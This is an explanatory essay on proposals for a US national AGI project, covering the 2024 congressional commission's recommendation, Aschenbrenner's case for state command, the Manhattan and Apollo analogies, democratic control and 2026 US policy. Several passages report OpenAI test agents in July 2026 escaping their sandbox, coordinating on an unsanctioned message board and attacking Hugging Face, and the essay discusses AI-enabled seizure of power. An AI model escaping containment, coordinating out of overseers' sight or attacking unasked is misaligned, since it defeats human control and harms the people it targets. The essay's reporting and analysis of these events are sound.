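# Who would benefit from a national AGI project, and what it would do to democracy

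## What a national AGI project is, and what "benefit" and "democratic" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though some definitions are far more demanding than others. A national AGI project is a large programme, led or directed by a state, to build such a system. Since 2024, a US congressional commission and some researchers and politicians have proposed one. Their proposals differ widely: a secret military programme, a public one modelled on the Moon landings, or state ownership of existing companies. Most of the debate is about the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

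To make a modern AI model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips and computing time are called *compute*. This process produces a very large file of numbers called the *model weights*. Anyone who has the file and enough compute can run the model, and can usually retrain it to behave differently. Control over an AGI would therefore depend largely on who holds the weights and who can afford to run them.

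### What the commission recommended

The best-known official proposal for a national AGI project comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a panel that advises Congress on the national-security side of trade with China. The first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Many of the list's more than thirty items concern import rules and investment screening. The commission sent its annual report to Congress on 19 November 2024 (USCC, *2024 Executive Summary*, 2024), five months after Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a government AGI project in an essay.

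Under the commission's proposal, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. The secretary of defense would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the top grade in the Pentagon's system for priority orders. Suppliers must put DX-rated orders ahead of all their other orders, including military orders with a lower rating. The project could therefore get chips or power equipment before other customers.

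The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but adds that they would beat the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine that worked as well as a competent professional would meet the first standard but not the second, so officials running a programme with that target would have trouble saying when they had reached it.

The gaps are more serious. The recommendation contains no budget and no rules on who would own the resulting models, what the project would publish, or who would share in the gains. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) the following February that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Such an arrangement is closer to a very large procurement scheme than to the programme that built the atomic bomb,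 and Kuiken himself also brought up Apollo.

In a trade policy item on the same list, USCC wants Congress to strengthen "the accountability of the executive branch to Congress". The AGI item would give the executive branch broad new contracting powers with no such condition. The omission may just be for brevity, since the item is less than a page long. But the item leaves nearly every question about democratic control unanswered.

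### How many projects, who owns them, and how open they are

People in this debate often use "national project", "nationalisation" and "secret project" interchangeably, but the terms involve three separate questions: how many projects train the most advanced models, who owns those projects, and how open they are. Four cases, two of them historical, show how the answers can vary.

| Case | How many | Who owns it | How open |
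|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One in the United States, with British and Canadian help | The federal government; companies and universities ran the sites under contract | Secret, even from most of Congress |
| Apollo | One in the United States, racing a Soviet programme | The federal government, through the civilian agency NASA; private contractors built most of the hardware | Public goal, public budget, missions on live television |
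| Today's private laboratories | Several, in competition | Private investors and shareholders | Wide access to products; the best models' weights mostly stay private |
| A public laboratory that publishes its models | One or many | A state or a public institution | Anyone can download the weights |

On Kuiken's description, a state could also pay and direct several companies while owning none of them. It could push the leading companies to merge into one private firm, which would be centralisation without nationalisation. Or it could take a public stake in each company and leave them all competing. Someone can object to secrecy without opposing public ownership, or want public ownership without wanting a single project.

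Openness can mean sharing information about a project or sharing what it makes, and a project can do one without the other. Apollo's budget and failures were public, but the public couldn't use its rockets. A private AI laboratory is nearly the reverse, because anyone with a credit card can use the product, but outsiders learn mostly what the company chooses to tell them about how it works.

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of options for releasing the models themselves. At one end, a developer puts every part of the system up for download, and at the other, only a select group knows that the model exists. Between these, a developer can, for example, let customers send queries to a model that stays on its own servers. The paper also warns that a model may not stay as closed as its developer intends. Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA language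 model to researchers and others whom it approved case by case, but the weights leaked onto a file-sharing network about a week later. Google researchers withheld the code for an image technique that they thought people might misuse, but one person reproduced it in eleven days. A national project that depends on keeping its models closed would need much better security than Meta's release had, and one that published its weights could never take them back.

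The public laboratory in the table is partly hypothetical, but BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, comes fairly close. According to Seger and colleagues, the French government funded it, the start-up Hugging Face coordinated the project, and more than 1,000 volunteers developed the model over a year. BLOOM was not an attempt at AGI, and a start-up organised it, so it is evidence only that a modest project can take public money and publish its model.

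### Who benefits, and what "democratising AI" means

Supporters of a national project usually say that the public will benefit. That could mean money (profits, wages, tax revenue), useful things like medicines or cheap access to AI, or safety from foreign enemies. Who benefits is a separate question from how much. The commission's stated goal was "U.S. AGI leadership", while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that the benefits should go "to all of humanity, ideally". These goals can conflict, because a project could do very well for Americans while leaving poorer countries further behind. Seger and colleagues list avoiding a wider gap between nations as one reason to share AI profits.

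"Democratic" is an even slipperier word. Seger and colleagues looked at how AI companies were using the phrase "democratising AI" and found four meanings.

People who call AI "democratic" most often mean that more people can use it. Stability AI meant this when it announced that its image generator, Stable Diffusion, would "empower billions of people to create stunning art within seconds". Others mean that people outside a few companies can build and modify AI systems. They argue that a narrow group of developers will miss what other people need, and that more outsiders examining a model will find more of its flaws.

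Sharing the gains is a separate matter. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if a handful of companies on the US West Coast took most of the value. Governments could tax the profits and distribute the revenue, perhaps as a basic income. Another proposal is the Windfall Clause, under which a company binds itself to donate a meaningful portion of its profits in any year when they exceed a set share of world economic output, for example 1%. At 1%, the threshold would be roughly a trillion dollars, far more than any company has ever earned in a year, so signatories would pay nothing unless AI made them extraordinarily profitable.

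Another meaning is shared control, in which the people AI affects have a say in whether and how anyone builds, uses and releases it. They might have that say through ordinary legislation, public hearings, or a citizens' assembly chosen by lot to mirror the population.

Academic papers, like company announcements, can be vague about what "democratising" a technology means. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) reports that 75% of the language processing and machine learning papers that took up democratising the technology stated no goal for it. When papers did state a goal, it was mainly wider access and use.

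A project can easily deliver one of these things without the rest. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs. Few people apart from pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it directly, and somebody could use it to invent toxins. If a state ran the system in a restricted facility and made the medicines available to anyone who needed them, the benefits would spread widely, but only a few people would use or develop the system. Access to the medicines wouldn't show whether control was democratic, which would depend on who decided to restrict the system and whether voters or their representatives could reverse that decision.

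Stable Diffusion is roughly the opposite case. Stability AI let anyone download and alter the model, which widened both its use and its development. The company's chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, spoke against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But the company decided to release the model, and Seger and colleagues point out that Mostaque defended that decision without addressing who ought to make it.

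They conclude that control comes before the other three, because spreading use, development or profits is good only where it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. Sometimes those people will prefer restrictions, as with certain medicines or laboratories that handle dangerous materials. This seems right, but it assumes a working democratic process, which partly depends on the things it is supposed to govern. Citizens who cannot get independent experts to examine a system, or who rely on its owner for their income, are in a poor position to control it.

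*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) treats control as a matter of degree and proposes "Democracy Levels", milestones for organisations that want to move decisions about AI towards democratic processes. Its examples of first steps are Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which the public helped to write rules for a model. Both are voluntary, and the companies can stop them.

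### Four tests of democratic control

A state needs a stricter standard than a company does, since it can also tax people and imprison them. "Democratic control" of a national AGI project can be broken into four conditions that an outsider could check:

- A law authorises the project. The legislature has voted for it, funded it and set limits on what it may do. A president's order on its own does not meet this condition.
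- The project answers to elected bodies. Legislators outside the leader's own circle can see what it is doing, question the people in charge, and cut off the money.
- Courts and the press can challenge it. Someone whom the project harms can sue with a real chance of winning, and journalists can report on its failures.
- It cannot keep its leaders in office. If the people who direct the project lose an election, they leave, and their successors take it over intact.

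A project can pass some of these and fail others. Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project, but only a few members knew what the money was for, and wartime censorship kept newspapers from reporting on it. Apollo did much better, because legislators debated NASA's budget in public every year and cut it sharply from the late 1960s.

The historical comparisons help least with the fourth condition, because neither programme tested it much. Atomic bombs and Moon rockets are of little use against a domestic opponent in an election. An AGI might be more useful, because the system that does scientific research could also watch political opponents, produce propaganda, or do the work of officials who would refuse an illegal order.

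### Where things stand in December 2026

No programme of the kind that the commission described exists in December 2026, though the US government has launched several things that sound like one. The Trump administration now calls AI in general "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, so a federal body with those words in its name may have nothing to do with building AGI.

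The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered on 24 November 2025, is the closest in form to a national AGI project. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as the flagship programme for AI in science, joining 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. It is large and state-led, but its stated purpose is to apply AI to hard scientific problems, which it can do with models that private companies have already built. A government that wanted an AGI project might well start with the national laboratories, some of which date back to the Manhattan Project, but the work would need a new goal and probably much more compute.

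The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement between Trump and leading technology companies. It fits the administration's approach, which Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes as pushing the industry towards internal controls and external reviews. The accord covers how companies check themselves. It does not create a state programme to build AI, and the companies still own their models and choose their own research.

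Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to ensure, in his words, that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and the investor David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

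The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at about the start of February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. The administration can extend its work or hand its functions to an agency. Its budget is undisclosed. The Force will not build models. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that it will not function as a research laboratory, and officials told the Journal, according to Hindustan Times, that industry would remain the primary vehicle for managing risks. Trump has said that the Force will also deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but this is consultation and gives them no vote.

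The Department of Justice announced the newest federal body, a Super Intelligence Task Force, on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its job is to coordinate investigations and prosecutions that involve AI, and to protect American AI technology from misuse. It has no role in developing AI either.

The larger change came two days before that announcement, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. WilmerHale's client note *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (24 November 2026) reports 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44 in their favor, with a few races not counted. From January 2027 they will control the committees, including their hearings and subpoenas. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, House Democrats have already asked five leading AI companies to report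 safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

Commentators disagree about how much AI legislation will follow the election. The morning after the vote, the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. He may be right about the direction, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and on the November count Democrats are five short. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Democrats are far short of that. The law firm Jones Walker expects friction more than sweeping reform. Its *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that the election does not undo the AI measures that the executive branch adopted on its own authority. Congress can still investigate those measures and refuse to fund them.

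The power over money matters most for a national AGI project, because the commission addressed its recommendation to Congress. The incoming majority has shown more interest in restraining AI than in building it. MeriTalk reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the party's first order of business to be a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, and that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed. Clayton has rejected a pause. A bill for a Manhattan-style programme would need votes from a party that includes this faction, and the signature of a president whose task force plans to leave most of the work to industry.

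## The case for a state-led project: the Manhattan and Apollo models

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for a government AGI project in June 2024, in *The Project*, a chapter of his online essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. He expects superintelligence soon after AGI, because huge numbers of AGIs could do AI research and make a decade's progress in a year.

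### Aschenbrenner's argument for state command

Aschenbrenner starts from the premise that superintelligence will be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon there is. It could hack an enemy's systems, or design stealthy drone swarms that destroy a country's nuclear forces before they can respond. He thinks the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war.

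He then asks who should hold such a weapon. In a democracy, elected governments command the armed forces, and the companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are not allowed to possess a finished one. A company that trained a superintelligence would have the finished weapon. Aschenbrenner thinks its chief executive could plausibly overthrow the US government without the staff's cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their work.

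The third step compares institutions. Aschenbrenner writes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested. He presumably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, by contrast, have a record that goes back centuries. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-established institutions over newly designed ones. He also points out that the US military could already seize power, and nobody tries to prevent that by giving private companies nuclear arsenals.

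Aschenbrenner also gives two practical reasons why the state has to be in command. He expects Chinese spies to try to steal the model weights, and he doubts that any private company could stop them without help from the intelligence agencies. He also argues that competing companies would be afraid to slow down for safety, while a single project with a clear lead could give up some of that lead to be more careful.

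He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture in which the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, and he doesn't insist on nationalisation. He also wants Congress involved, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because he thinks it would be a mistake to repeat the secrecy of the bomb project, which was hidden even from the vice president.

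The second step is hard to fault if the first is right. The comparison of institutions is weaker because it sets an old state against young, lightly regulated companies and leaves out private companies under strict public rules. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation may suit a world in which AI develops slowly, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week, too fast for regulators to keep up. Much of his case for state command rather than regulation therefore depends on his forecast of how fast AI will develop. The state's old institutions also depend on people who can refuse illegal orders, and AI may replace those people.

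Distrust of company boards can also lead to a civilian programme. Alex Leader, a consultant, responded to the OpenAI affair a month later by proposing a National AGI Development Agency in *Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023). It would gather experts as the Manhattan Project did, explain itself to the public as Apollo did, and spread research over many institutions as ARPANET did. (ARPANET was the Pentagon-funded computer network that grew into the internet.) He suggested a special tax on technology companies to help pay for it. Leader is vaguer than Aschenbrenner about how one agency could be both centralised and decentralised.

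### Civilian uses later

In Aschenbrenner's account, the public's first benefit would be safety from foreign enemies. He covers the rest in a short passage, where he writes that the state would keep the military uses for itself, but once "the initial peril has passed", the companies in the project, and others, would develop civilian uses privately.

Aschenbrenner offers two main precedents for government projects leading to civilian uses. The first nuclear chain reaction was a government project, and the state kept the weapons, but private companies went on to build nuclear power plants. Boeing worked with the military to develop the B-29, which cost more than the Manhattan Project, and then the B-47 and B-52. It used the technology from these bombers for the 707, the airliner that opened the jet age. Aschenbrenner also expects companies to release open models a couple of years behind the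 best ones, which would spread the benefits further.

In one respect, these examples support his argument more strongly than he claims. The 707 entered service in 1958, during the Cold War, so the public didn't have to wait for the danger to pass.

The two cases worked differently, though. Boeing had kept its own engineers and factories, and paid for the 707 prototype itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a near-total monopoly on nuclear technology, and companies could own reactors only after Congress rewrote the law in 1954. A merged AGI project under military security would probably start out closer to the nuclear case, and nothing in Aschenbrenner's plan requires the state to give up control. He gives no date or test for when the danger has passed, and names nobody outside the project who could decide that it has.

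AI also makes the separation harder. A bomber and an airliner are different machines, so a government can keep one and let a company sell the other. An AI system that can help design a vaccine may also be able to help with a pathogen, using the same weights. Every year, officials would have a reasonable security argument for delaying release. They could let companies sell access to a filtered version, as AI companies already filter their own products, but officials would still decide what to filter out and who could buy access.

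Even if the release comes on time, the companies inside the project would enter the civilian market after years of public money and privileged access to the technology. Customers would get useful products, and the government would collect ordinary taxes. Aschenbrenner proposes sharing peaceful benefits with other countries, but he doesn't propose giving American taxpayers a share of the profits from the technology they paid for.

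### A forecast with a date on it

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He predicts that the government will take charge, whatever anyone thinks of the idea. He expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities, such as "autonomously hacking critical systems". By 2027 or 2028, he expects the project to be under way, with a few hundred researchers moved to a secure site, the leading laboratories merged, and Congress appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power.

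The demonstration arguably came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

US policy has not followed Aschenbrenner's forecast so far. Neither the Genesis Mission nor the Super Intelligence Force is a project to build AGI, and no laboratories have merged. Washington has also been talking to China, its main rival, about AI. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, reported in mid-November that Trump and Xi Jinping were about to meet in Shenzhen, where observers expected them to continue that dialogue. None of this refutes the forecast, which has up to two years left. Aschenbrenner could also say that he expected the state to step in only once officials believed superintelligence was close,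 and most of them may not believe that yet.

Aschenbrenner predicts a government AGI project, but that prediction alone is not a reason to want one. He argues that if a project is inevitable, starting early is better than scrambling at the end. That's sensible advice if the project really is inevitable, but Congress has no reason to follow it if lawmakers can choose not to have a project.

Governments have often declined to take over industries their militaries depend on. Armies need steel, electricity and computers, which governments mostly buy from private suppliers who also sell to everyone else. The US Navy can keep a submarine's design secret without running the steel mills. Whether AGI could work the same way depends on how much work it takes to turn a trained model into a usable weapon. If that requires a lot of secret data, special equipment and expert adaptation, the state can guard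 that work and leave the rest of the industry alone. If the model can plan and run a serious attack with little or no adaptation, guarding that work is useless. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for the second possibility, since the agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. Even then, the state could set strict rules for the companies, or station inspectors in them, without running the research.

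### Is the bomb the right comparison?

Much of Aschenbrenner's case rests on likening superintelligence to nuclear weapons, and people dispute that analogy on several grounds.

Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks Aschenbrenner's argument for a "sane chain of command" rightly draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. But the nuclear chain of command carries the same danger, because the president alone can order a launch, from anywhere on Earth. Gibbons cites polling in which most Americans are uncomfortable with this authority, and members of Congress have introduced bills to limit it.

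Gibbons still thinks a president is under better control than an AI executive. Voters choose the president. Congress can impeach, the vice president and cabinet can use the 25th Amendment to remove a president who is unfit to serve, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of armed conflict. AI executives answer to investors and shareholders. This is close to Aschenbrenner's view, but Gibbons favors a different policy, with oversight and regulation that bind everyone involved. She also admits there are legitimate questions about how the president's guardrails work in practice. An obvious one is speed, since a launch takes minutes and only an officer's refusal could work that quickly.

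Her other objection concerns custody. The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, so that nobody steals one or launches it by accident. AI companies, by contrast, make money by distributing their product as widely and quickly as they can. A state project could keep its models in-house, but it would still have to control the models themselves. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents set up an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided into teams and found a weakness that let them onto the internet. The state's long experience of guarding weapons would help against spies, but much less against an AI system, because warheads don't act on their own.

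AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* criticizes the analogy on strategic grounds. A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI comes in degrees. There may never be a day on which a country plainly "has" AGI in the way that the Soviet Union had the bomb after its first test in August 1949. If so, Aschenbrenner's promise of civilian uses later becomes less credible, because the race would have no obvious point at which a country could relax. He would answer that AI research done by AIs could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. That is possible, but the history of the bomb isn't evidence that AI will develop that way.

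AI also differs from the Manhattan Project in who started it. The US government began the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science, which is why an October 2026 article in Mint calls the two undertakings polar opposites. The historian Adam Tooze, in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's 'Manhattan Project'"), traces AI to private companies and the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. He thinks that invoking Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, gives people a sanitised picture of the present danger. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, notes that the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector. The government would now have to buy, merge or give orders to companies that already have the researchers, the chips and the customers.

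### An Apollo programme instead

The space race offers a different model. Liu and Widder recount that after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a strong language model in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Sputnik was the Soviet satellite that convinced many Americans in 1957 that they were falling behind, and the US response eventually led to the Moon landings.

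Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, responded to the commission that April in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They agree that the United States should lead in AGI but object to using the Manhattan Project as the model.

Their first objection is about trust. People adopt a technology when they understand its risks and think the benefits are larger. When they lose trust, they use it less and governments over-regulate it. Chessen and Martell give the example of nuclear power, which they say has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public confidence because people associated it with weapons and feared invisible radiation. Aschenbrenner uses the same industry to argue that civilian uses flourish after a secret military project.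 Both are partly right, since private companies did build many reactors and the boom did end. But construction costs and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also contributed heavily to the industry's decline, so the decline is weak evidence that military origins doomed it.

The objection about power is that democracy depends on spreading it out, and a secret, centralised programme would put it in a few hands. Aschenbrenner worries more about an executive who commands a superintelligence without a mandate, but Chessen and Martell think it would be worse for a small group of officials to command it out of public view.

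They also doubt that the United States would win the race that such a programme might start. Training larger models takes data centres and electricity, and China is very good at building infrastructure. They cite Chinese plans for 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, and annual growth in generating capacity five times that of the United States. Export controls on chips give the United States an advantage, but China can use more of its older chips and run them more efficiently. They don't expect secrecy to work either, because knowledge of how to build modern AI has spread around the world since 2017.

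Their central claim is therefore that AGI will be a general-purpose technology, not a "wonder weapon" that guarantees victory just by existing, and that the country that uses it best will gain the most.

### Ding's diffusion theory

Chessen and Martell rely for that claim on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about why some countries overtake others after a technological revolution. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review for the International Monetary Fund, summarizes the book's central claim that the broad adoption of general-purpose technologies across many sectors drives long-run growth and decides which nations rise.

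A general-purpose technology is one that engineers can keep improving for decades, that many industries can use, and that brings its full benefit only when its users invent other things to go with it. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor, until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. In the United States, the big rise in productivity came in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations opened.

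Ding argues against the older leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by being the first to dominate a few new, fast-growing industries and taking the profits. On Ding's account, a country can invent a technology first, or lead the industry that makes it, and still lose to a country that spreads technology more widely through its economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in advanced chemicals, but the United States did better at spreading machine tools and standardised parts from one industry to the next, because it had a broader supply of ordinary mechanical engineers who could adapt them. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and several kinds of chip, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but computers spread more widely through the US economy. On this account, a country should build what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning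 the schools, training and professional standards that give thousands of ordinary firms somebody who knows how to use the new technology.

If AGI is like this, a Manhattan-style project would have the wrong goal. The country would invent AGI first, but the project would then restrict the use that produces most of the value.

Ding's theory is hard to apply to AGI for two reasons. First, the bottleneck in his cases is human skill. An AI that could do the work of a competent engineer might also do the adapting, and adoption might then take a few years instead of forty. Aschenbrenner expects something like this when he writes of AI "drop-in remote workers". Second, Aschenbrenner also worries about a military lead lasting months, which a theory of economic growth over decades doesn't rule out. AGI could be both a general-purpose technology and a decisive weapon. Ding's evidence is a good reason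 to doubt that being first is enough, but not to think that being second would be safe.

The other difficulty is that Ding explains national power rather than who benefits within a country. By diffusion, he means that many firms and sectors use a technology. A country can use AI in every industry while most of the gains go to the owners of the firms. Wide use makes it easier for many people to benefit, but how much they benefit depends on how far the gains reach them through wages, prices and taxes.

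### Who would benefit from each part

Chessen and Martell present all seven parts of their programme as good for Americans in general, but the people who would probably gain first differ a good deal from part to part.

| Part of the programme | What it would pay for | Who would probably gain first |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading AI through society | AI education, advice offices for small businesses, shared tools for particular industries | Small firms, and workers who learn to use AI |
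| Civilian applications | Personalised teaching, health care, more responsive government, cyber defence | Pupils, patients and other users of public services |
| Alternative research | Approaches to AGI that companies neglect because their money is in generative AI | University researchers and start-ups |
| Safety and security | Research on preventing accidents, testing for threats, protecting models from theft | The public, and the companies that own the models |
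| National data infrastructure | Data from robots and other machines, and records of how experts solve problems | AI developers |
| Energy | More generation, especially nuclear, and a better-run grid | Power companies and data centres; households if prices fall |
| Diplomacy | Talks to avoid a militarised race with China | People in both countries, and elsewhere |

The first two parts are the most clearly public. The advice offices would copy agricultural extension, which has sent advisers to American farmers since 1914 to teach them methods developed at public universities. A plumbing firm with twelve employees can't hire its own AI specialists the way a large company can, so this money would reach people whom the market serves badly.

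The data and energy parts look different, because AI companies need both badly and taxpayers would provide them under this plan. Chessen and Martell also want federal data rules to replace differing state rules, which would save money for companies that operate in many states. Experts whose methods went into a national dataset might be replaced by the AI trained on it. Cheaper electricity and better AI could help nearly everyone, so none of this makes the spending wrong. But the article proposes no public share in the profits, no price conditions and no requirement to publish the resulting models. It also doesn't divide the budget, and a programme that put 80% into energy and data would benefit quite different people from one that put 80% into teaching and advice.

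### How Americans saw Apollo

Chessen and Martell criticise the Manhattan Project for its single purpose, but Apollo had one too. In May 1961 President Kennedy called for the country to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA organised itself around that goal. A seven-part programme to improve education, health care, energy supply and diplomacy has no single goal or clear end point. It is closer to a package of social and industrial policies, and it resembles Apollo mainly in its public, civilian leadership and the hope of spin-offs.

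Even the educational legacy is mixed evidence for a grand project. Chessen and Martell mention that Martell's mother earned a mathematics degree through an Apollo-related scholarship in 1962, only a year after Kennedy's announcement. But Congress had already started funding more science education in 1958, in response to Sputnik, which suggests that a government can train a generation in new skills without a moonshot to justify it.

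Openness did not make Apollo popular either. In a 1961 Gallup poll reported in Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*, 33% of Americans favoured the programme and 58% opposed it. Launius (2003) gathered later polls in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*. Throughout the 1960s, between 45% and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. Most did not think Apollo was worth its cost, except at the time of the first landing in July 1969, when 53% did.

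Public enthusiasm for the Moon landing faded quickly. In an April 1970 Harris poll reported by The New Atlantis, 39% said the landing had been worth $4 billion a year for nine years, and 56% said it had not. According to Scientific American, the share who thought it had been worth the cost later rose, from 47% in 1979 to 77% in 1989. Launius warns that answers about space funding depend heavily on how the question is worded, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But he finds the general pattern consistent enough to conclude that the government went to the Moon for Cold War reasons, and that the public acquiesced in the program more than it demanded it.

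Opposition to Apollo was often about who benefited. In 1967 Martin Luther King said there was "a striking absurdity" in spending billions to reach an empty Moon and only a fraction of that on crowded slums (quoted in *Public Opinion About Space Exploration*). In 1969 the poverty rate was 31.1% for African Americans and 9.5% for white Americans, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*. The day before Apollo 11 launched, Ralph Abernathy, King's successor as head of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led 25 poor families to the Kennedy Space Center to protest against the country's "distorted sense of national priorities". They brought farm wagons drawn by four mules, though accounts of the protest's size vary, and Niiler (2019) reports 500 protesters with two mules and one wagon. A historian recalls in an American Archive of Public Broadcasting recording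 that Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, met the protesters and heard their concerns.

This history shows that a public programme can be unpopular. The best argument for the Apollo model is that its openness allowed people who would gain little from the programme to object, and gave Congress a reason to examine its cost. Abernathy knew what the government was building, roughly what it cost and where to find the man in charge. Nobody could have led a similar march to Los Alamos in 1944, because the work there was secret.

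An AGI programme would begin with less public goodwill than its supporters might hope. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece hostile to the industry, collects several polls from 2026. In a Pew survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup found that 71% opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area, which suggests that the energy part of Chessen and Martell's plan could meet local opposition. Americans already distrust AI that private companies develop and sell openly, and the secrecy of a military project could well deepen that distrust.

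### What $100 billion a year would buy

Chessen and Martell write that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) a year, or $100 billion today. The programmes reached that share only in their peak years, so a decade of spending at that level would be considerably larger than Apollo relative to the economy.

It would still be small beside private investment. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year. The sum is short:

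$100 billion ÷ $725 billion ≈ 0.14, or about one-seventh.

The comparison overstates the gap a little. The four companies invest around the world, their total includes things like warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and much of their AI hardware serves customers instead of training new models. But the comparison also leaves out every other AI company.

NASA could direct the space industry in the 1960s because it was the only buyer for Moon rockets. AI companies have hundreds of millions of other customers. A government that offered them extra funding equal to a seventh of the four giants' investment would be a very important client, but it could not dictate their research.

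The budget would also pay for little training at the frontier. Chessen and Martell themselves expect that training a single model could cost $100 billion by 2027. If they are right, the state could spend a whole year's budget on one model and have nothing left for teachers, power plants or safety research.

The same money would make a large difference where companies spend little. Split equally, it would give each of the seven parts about $14 billion a year, more than the National Science Foundation's annual budget of roughly $9 billion in recent years. That could pay for a lot of safety testing, or make an AI adviser affordable for most small businesses. An Apollo-sized budget therefore suits Chessen and Martell's aim of diffusion fairly well, but it doesn't suit a government that wants to command the most advanced models.

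Aschenbrenner expects a much larger project, with Congress appropriating trillions of dollars. He points out that Congress approved spending of more than 10% of GDP within weeks when Covid struck, which is 25 times Apollo's share of GDP. A government that spent at that rate could outbid the companies, though it would probably need a comparable emergency to get the votes.

The state also has leverage that requires little spending, such as the DX priority rating in the commission's proposal. Governments can also refuse permits, restrict exports or exclude a company from public contracts. Courts limit how far such pressure can go. When Anthropic would not give way on the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance, it lost its contract with the Department of Defense, which designated it a "supply chain risk". According to Gibbons, the courts have found that action unlawful.

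## The case for public ownership of advanced AI

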